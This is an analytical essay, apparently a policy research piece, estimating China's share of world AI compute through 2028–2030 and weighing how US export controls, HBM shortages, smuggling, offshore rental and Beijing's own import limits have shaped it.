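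The projection that Nvidia will produce nearly 100 million H100e in 2028 is uncertain because it depends on how much memory each chip uses. Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra will have 256 gigabytes, although early reports put it at one terabyte and later ones at as little as 192 gigabytes. If Nvidia used 512 gigabytes, the same supply of HBM would equip about half as many chips, and Huawei's output would be closer to 2% of Nvidia's.

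### What could raise China's share

If the world's stock doubles in both 2027 and 2028, three-quarters of the compute in existence at the end of 2028 will be less than two years old. The share inside China would then depend mostly on new chips:

share at the end of 2028 ≈ 0.25 × 6.3% + 0.75 × share of new compute

If China got 2% of new compute, it would end up with about 3% of the stock, and if it got 5%, it would have a little over 5%. To get back to 12% of the stock, China would need almost 14% of new compute for two years, roughly three times its share in 2026.

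Chinese HBM alone will not supply that much. Smuggled memory could help, but even if Huawei got ten times as much of it as Chinese factories supply to the company, its output in 2028 would rise to only 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei could also keep making chips with slower memory, which supply more than 40% of its compute in 2026. This is probably the easiest way for it to exceed Epoch AI's 1%, though these chips suit fewer kinds of work.

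If Huawei had enough memory, SMIC's capacity would limit its output. Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. They expect those lines to have a capacity of 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. At the yields assumed earlier for the Ascend 950, that would be 10 to 18 million H100e after packaging losses. Nvidia's output should be around 47 million H100e that year, if it grows steadily between Epoch AI's figures for 2026 and 2028. China could therefore reach a fifth to two-fifths of Nvidia's output, but only by giving up the phone processors and other chips that SMIC makes on the same lines. Patel and colleagues' baseline uses at most 20,000 wafers a month, a quarter of the expected capacity.

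Legal imports could raise China's share faster than any Chinese factory could. The Council on Foreign Relations found that if the US exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more compute than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Added to the middle case, they would have brought the share inside China to between 11 and 12%. That much compute will matter less in later years, because 3 million H100e was about 9% of world output in 2026 and will be perhaps 2% in 2028.

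Rented chips may matter most, because they improve as fast as Nvidia's do. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule on remote access could cost Nvidia $44 to 62 billion of data-centre revenue in 2027, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At about $16,000 per H100e, the price of a B300, that money would buy 2.8 to 3.9 million H100e. Some of the lost revenue would have come from customers with no link to China, and some from networking equipment. Still, the forecast suggests that without the rule, Chinese companies might have gained more compute abroad in 2027 than from all sources inside China in 2026.

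### The outlook for 2030

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is 12 to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028. Nvidia's output will presumably grow between 2028 and 2030. If it doubled and Nvidia kept about two-thirds of the market, the world would add around 300 million H100e in 2030, and Huawei's share would be 4 to 6%.

China's share would be higher if compute grew more slowly in the rest of the world. Europe 2031 forecasts that the yearly growth of world AI compute, measured in power, will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. The shortage would hold back Nvidia's suppliers but not Huawei's, which have no EUV machines. An earlier version of Europe 2031's forecast cites the AI Futures Project's newer assumption that China's share rises from 11% in 2026 to nearly 16% by the end of the decade,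 while America's falls from 87% to 84%. These are probably shares of power, in which case 16% would be only about 7% when measured in H100e.

Electricity could also limit the growth of usable compute in the United States. *Escape Velocity* (2026), by the technology research firm Futurum, reports waits of five to seven years for new grid connections in the main American AI regions, while China has spare capacity. But China is short of chips, and American companies can build data centers in other regions or countries.

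Futurum is much more optimistic about China than Epoch AI is. It forecasts that by 2028 further US export controls will no longer limit what Chinese AI can do. It expects SMIC to reach good yields at 5 nm by the end of 2027 and CXMT to make HBM4 by 2028. Its main evidence is that Huawei's revenue from AI processors grew from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

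These numbers are hard to reconcile with other reports. Four quarters at $4.73 billion would come to $19 billion, well above the $12 billion that Huawei expects for all of 2026. Futurum also describes CXMT as already shipping memory equivalent to HBM3E in 2026, but in late October the company was still weeks away from limited production and was losing most of what it made. Futurum agrees that HBM is the constraint on Huawei, so a delay at CXMT would also push back Futurum's date for Huawei's processors.

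Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Futurum expects Huawei to come within a generation of the older Nvidia chips already in use, which it considers sufficient, but not to match Blackwell. China could reach that point while its share of world compute kept falling. Whether that would be enough depends on how much the best models gain from more compute, and in AI 2027 they gain a great deal.

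Shares of the Chinese market can mislead in a similar way. In August, TrendForce (2026) expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026, up from the half it had forecast the previous December. The middle case is similar, with Chinese designers supplying 1.1 million of the 1.19 million H100e that buyers obtained legally. But their share is so high largely because Beijing kept out the H200s. Letting in the 600,000 from Hong Kong would cut their share to about 60% while giving China more compute.

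The Chinese government reportedly plans to spend $295 billion on data centres, with 80% of the components coming from domestic suppliers. That is about half of what Dean expected the world to spend on AI data centres in 2026. If half the money went on AI chips, and 80% of that on Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 each, it would pay for 5.9 million chips, or about 3 million H100e. Huawei would need nearly 30 million HBM stacks to make them, about twenty times what Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to produce in 2026. Later Ascends should offer more compute for the money, but they also need more memory per chip. The plan guarantees that CXMT and Huawei can sell whatever they make and gives them a reason to expand, but the money cannot buy many more chips until the new memory factories are running.

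## What export controls have changed

US export controls have probably cut the AI compute inside China at the end of 2026 to less than half of what it would otherwise have been. Most of that effect is recent, because until recently Chinese companies could draw on stockpiles and rent chips abroad. Some of the shortage comes from Beijing's import limits and Chinese companies' lower spending.

### China's compute without the controls

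Trade before the controls gives a rough idea of what China would have bought. China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue at the time, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Blablová and Rahman put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI compute market at 90%. Dean puts Nvidia's share of the world market at about 60%. If all three proportions had held, China's share of world compute would be

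0.6 × (20 to 25%) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 13 to 17%

| | Inside China | Including chips rented abroad | Without controls (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.8 million H100e (9%) | 2.8 million (14%) | 2.7 to 3.3 million |
| End of 2026 | 3.5 million (6%) | 5 to 6 million (9 to 11%) | 7.3 to 9.2 million |

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use about as much compute as they might have had without the controls, but more than a third of it was in other countries. In 2026 they fell behind, even counting rented chips.

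The last column may be too high, because American spending on AI rose sharply after the first controls and would have lowered China's share even without them. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, found that American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese companies did in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. If the controls caused all of that change, they halved Chinese spending in 2025, but if the American boom caused most of it, the controls had much less effect than the table suggests.

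### Finished chips, memory and tools

The controls on finished chips were the easiest to get around. Chinese companies switched from H100s to H800s and then H20s, and they smuggled or rented the chips they could not buy. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concluded that these controls had not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models, but may have made those models harder to serve to users. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model after releasing it, presumably because it had too few chips.

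The same essay cites press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused. It suggests that the controls may have added to the waste by convincing officials that AI chips were important, which led state-owned companies to buy chips for political reasons. The author calls the evidence for this weak.

Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to work but are harder to evade. American pressure on the Netherlands stopped SMIC from getting its first EUV machine in 2019. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would otherwise have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. That is speculative, since Intel and Samsung have EUV machines and are still far behind TSMC. TSMC's capacity below 7 nm is now more than 11 times Huawei and SMIC's capacity at 7 nm, according to Goujon and colleagues.

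The effect of the HBM rule depends on how many chips Huawei could make if it had all the memory it wanted. Goujon and colleagues calculate that in 2027 China could produce logic dies for about 1.2 million Ascends with the worst yields and a quarter of its 7 nm capacity, or more than 6 million with a 50% yield and half the capacity. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is already 1.5 million chips, half of them with slower memory. The HBM rule therefore makes Huawei's chips slower but hardly reduces their number if the lower figure is right, and reduces its output by millions of chips a year if the higher one is.

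The three kinds of control also reinforce one another. The tool controls keep CXMT from buying EUV machines and some other advanced tools, which makes it harder for China to replace the foreign memory that the HBM rule keeps out. So lifting only one rule might help China less than that rule's apparent importance suggests.

### Why the later rules took so long to have an effect

A ban on new supplies does not reduce output until buyers have used up their stockpiles. Huawei's share of the HBM stockpile was about 10.4 million stacks, and the company was using 6 or 7 million a year. At that rate its share would last a little over a year and a half, so a rule from December 2024 would start to limit production around the middle of 2026. Huawei's rising output in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the HBM rule failed.

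The AI Futures Project argues that DeepSeek succeeded because it bought many chips just before export controls tightened, and that its real costs were probably closer to $1.6 billion than to the $6 million in early reports.

Stockpiled chipmaking tools last longer than stockpiled memory, because each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes into a single chip, while a lithography machine can keep making chips for years. Foreign toolmakers' sales in China grew very quickly in 2023 and early 2024, then declined slightly, according to Goujon and colleagues.

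These machines still need foreign spare parts and servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress may include in the year-end defence budget, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop supplying them for export-controlled equipment in Chinese factories. If this pressure worked, it would reduce the output of machines that China already has. China could retaliate by restricting exports of magnets, tungsten and other materials that toolmakers need.

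### How much more Chinese companies pay

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If so, the same budget buys about 63% as much compute as it would without the controls (1 ÷ 1.6). The chip prices given earlier can be used to roughly check this estimate.

| Source | Price per H100e | Compared with a B300 | Price per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
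|---|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | $16,000 | | $5,000 |
| Smuggled chips, 2024 and 2025 | $15,000 to $23,000 | 6% less to 44% more | (not available) |
| Licensed H200 at $27,000, before tariff | $27,000 | 69% more | $5,600 |
| Ascend 950DT at $20,000 | $40,000 | 150% more | $5,000 |
| H20 at $12,000 | $80,000 | 400% more | $3,000 |
| H200 from a mainland dealer, October 2026 | about $110,000 | nearly 600% more | about $23,000 |

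A company that got half its compute from smuggled chips at $19,000 per H100e and half from 950DTs would pay 84% more than one that bought B300s. Adding rented chips would lower the average, so a 60% premium is plausible for 2025. That figure is probably too low for a company that wanted more Nvidia chips inside China in late 2026, when the dealer's price applied. Chinese companies paid no such premium per unit of memory bandwidth for the 950DT or the H20.

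### The case for tighter controls

The AI Futures Project considers enforcement cheap relative to its potential effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of only about $200 million, and CNAS had recommended adding $57 million, with $12 million for a chip registry and random inspections and $45 million to modernise the bureau. The project thinks strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay China's independence in chips from the early to the late 2030s. In that case, it expects the United States to keep a strong lead until at least 2035. With poor enforcement, it expects a slight US lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. It would prefer that the two countries agree to stop racing.

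This argument depends heavily on when the most capable AI arrives. The project says that China would be in a strong position if rapid AI-driven progress began only in the 2030s. A delay that covers 2027 and 2028 is much more valuable if those are the decisive years.

McGuire examines the opposite policy, selling China better chips, and assumes that Nvidia exports 3 million H200s in 2026. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei would make only about 1.3 million H100e that year and 2 million in 2027. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the H200s equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, the largest in operation when the Council on Foreign Relations published the analysis.

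Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times China's share of the compute produced in 2026. It also estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

But supporters of controls have tended to underestimate Huawei. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites the Institute for Progress's forecast that Huawei will produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents comes to about 350,000 B300-equivalents, more than twice the top of that range, although it includes chips with foreign memory.

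Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two scenarios. In the first, the United States stops smuggling, restricts foreign data centres and tightens controls on chipmaking tools, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second, it leaves these gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The 12-to-24-month lead is a judgement rather than a calculated result, and it also depends on stopping "distillation", in which Chinese companies train their models on American models' answers. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. That is close to the ratio at the end of 2026 if the United States still has about 72% of the world's compute and China has only the chips inside its borders.

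### The companies' interests

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits if they have fewer chips. An export ban can also improve the chip supply of American AI companies, including Anthropic. The Institute for Progress points out that H200s for China would use some of the same memory, packaging and foundry capacity as Blackwells for American customers.

Nvidia has the opposite interest. Technopolis News reports that critics claim as much as 20% of its revenue comes from demand linked to China. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix. Nvidia's position may be changing. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognises that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops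 Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

These interests are a reason to check the companies' numbers, but they do not make either argument wrong. McGuire's calculation, for instance, uses the two chipmakers' published plans, and anyone can repeat it.

### Do the controls help Huawei?

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has argued for years that the United States should compete for the Chinese market. In April 2026 he called conceding it "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. The worry is that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei instead. Huawei could then spend the revenue on better chips, more programmers would learn its software, and it would eventually compete with Nvidia abroad.

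Market shares seem to support this, since Chinese suppliers have largely replaced Nvidia in their home market. Chinese toolmakers have also gained. Goujon and colleagues found that the five largest grew by about 36% a year from mid-2024, while the five leading foreign suppliers' sales in China fell by about 3% a year. These figures exclude lithography, where China is weakest. Foreign companies still had roughly three-quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools.

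The usual reply is that Huawei already sells every chip it can make. The Institute for Progress argues that American chips would therefore add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's, and that the Chinese government would use procurement rules to protect demand for domestic chips whatever the US did. Anthropic adds that China began its largest programmes for chip self-sufficiency years before the controls.

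Huang's argument is weak for the next year or two, because memory limits Huawei's output more than money does, but it is stronger over a longer period. Scarcity lets Huawei charge more, and Chinese chipmakers that cannot import a tool have a reason to help local suppliers improve theirs. The United States put YMTC, the flash memory maker, on the Entity List in 2022, and the company now reportedly gets more than half of its tools from Chinese companies.

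### Adaptation and efficient models

Other critics think the controls cause a real shortage but that Chinese companies have learned to live with it. After visiting the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin described compute scarcity as "a managed condition rather than a crisis" (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Companies train their leading models mostly on Blackwell chips in other countries, and spend engineering time adapting other work to Chinese chips. Graylin thinks the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly", because these changes are costly but will outlast the controls, so each further restriction achieves less.

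The evidence of offshore training has grown stronger since ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips were suitable for it. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asia. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips. But Washington can restrict offshore training, and began to do so in November.

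Like AI 2027, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China can make up for a low national total by concentrating its compute. But it predicts that this strategy will fail in the long run if a single model comes to need millions of chips.

Efficient models such as DeepSeek's show that a company can do a lot with limited compute. But RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares such a company to a factory with fewer production lines, which can still make one flagship product but cannot make as many products or reach as many customers. Anthropic argues that efficiency multiplies the value of compute instead of replacing it, because researchers need chips to find better methods, and a company with more chips can use the same methods on a larger scale. This seems right where methods spread quickly, but it is less convincing where a cheaper model is already good enough for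 the task, since extra compute adds little there.

### The part of the shortage that Beijing chose

Beijing kept out most of the H200s that the United States licensed. If all 879,868 licensed chips were H200s and had reached users in the mainland, China would have added about 2.5 million H100e in 2026 instead of 1.7 million. Its share of the world's new compute would have been 7% instead of just under 5%.

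By a rough estimate, China would have added 13 to 17% of new compute without controls, or 4.7 to 5.8 million H100e. Beijing's refusal therefore accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the gap, and US controls and lower Chinese spending account for the rest. Beijing's share would be larger if Washington had been willing to license more chips. With McGuire's 3 million H200s, China would have added close to 4.7 million H100e.

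McGuire, writing in December 2025, thought Beijing had almost certainly refused the H20 to get permission for better chips. The timing fits, since Washington approved the H200 a few months later. But Beijing then held back most of the H200s too, so bargaining cannot be the whole explanation unless it was also hoping for Blackwells. Technopolis News reports that Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) similarly saw the limited approvals in July as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to aim for self-sufficiency.

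The US controls probably made Beijing more cautious about depending on US suppliers, since Chinese companies had already been cut off from them. Beijing's refusal of some compute is therefore partly an indirect effect of the controls.

### Why Chinese companies spend less

One possible reason Chinese cloud companies spend little is that they cannot buy enough chips, as McGuire argues. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, similarly said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans and that money had never been a problem.

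The other possible cause is weak revenue. Graylin reports that text models and general assistants earn little in China. Anthropic, though it supports the controls, also thinks Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute. Without the controls, Chinese developers might still have bought much less compute than their American competitors. However, their large orders for Nvidia's workstation cards suggest that at least the biggest companies have money they cannot spend on the chips they want.

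Prices could help separate these causes. A shortage would push Chinese prices above the world level, but weak demand would not. By October 2026 a mainland dealer was asking about four times Nvidia's assumed price for H200s, which points to a shortage. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million, according to AsiaOne. That is roughly nine times the price of eight B300s, if each server held eight chips. US rules ban Blackwells outright, while Beijing is now the main obstacle for H200s, so the higher markup on Blackwells suggests that US controls still matter more than Beijing's. The comparison is rough because dealers also charge for the rest of the server and for the risk of handling smuggled goods.

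A price for H200s in Hong Kong would be more useful, because its difference from the mainland price would mostly reflect Beijing's limits. Another test will come if Beijing releases the chips. If Chinese companies quickly put them to use and Huawei's sales and prices don't fall, the H200s will have added to supply, as the Institute for Progress predicts. If Huawei has to cut prices or output, Huang's argument will look stronger.

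The November rule may produce records of who rents chips abroad. Those records would show how much compute Chinese companies buy when they can pay close to the world price.

### Steady controls in the scenario, reversals in practice

AI 2027 assumes that the United States keeps its export controls in place but enforces them poorly. It was about right on enforcement in 2025, when smugglers brought in roughly as much compute as the scenario expected. But it was wrong to assume the controls would stay in place. In less than two years, Washington banned the H20, allowed it again, approved the much stronger H200 and then restricted rented computing.

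These reversals changed China's compute less than they might have, because Beijing became stricter as Washington became more lenient. They also gave Chinese companies a reason to stockpile chips whenever they expected a new restriction, which delays the effect of the next rule.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese government is so short of compute that it pools nearly every chip it can find. In 2026 the real government left about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which together had about a third as much compute as all the chips inside China at the start of the year. It apparently thought a stronger domestic chip industry was worth the delay, which would be strange if it expected the AI race to be decided in 2027.
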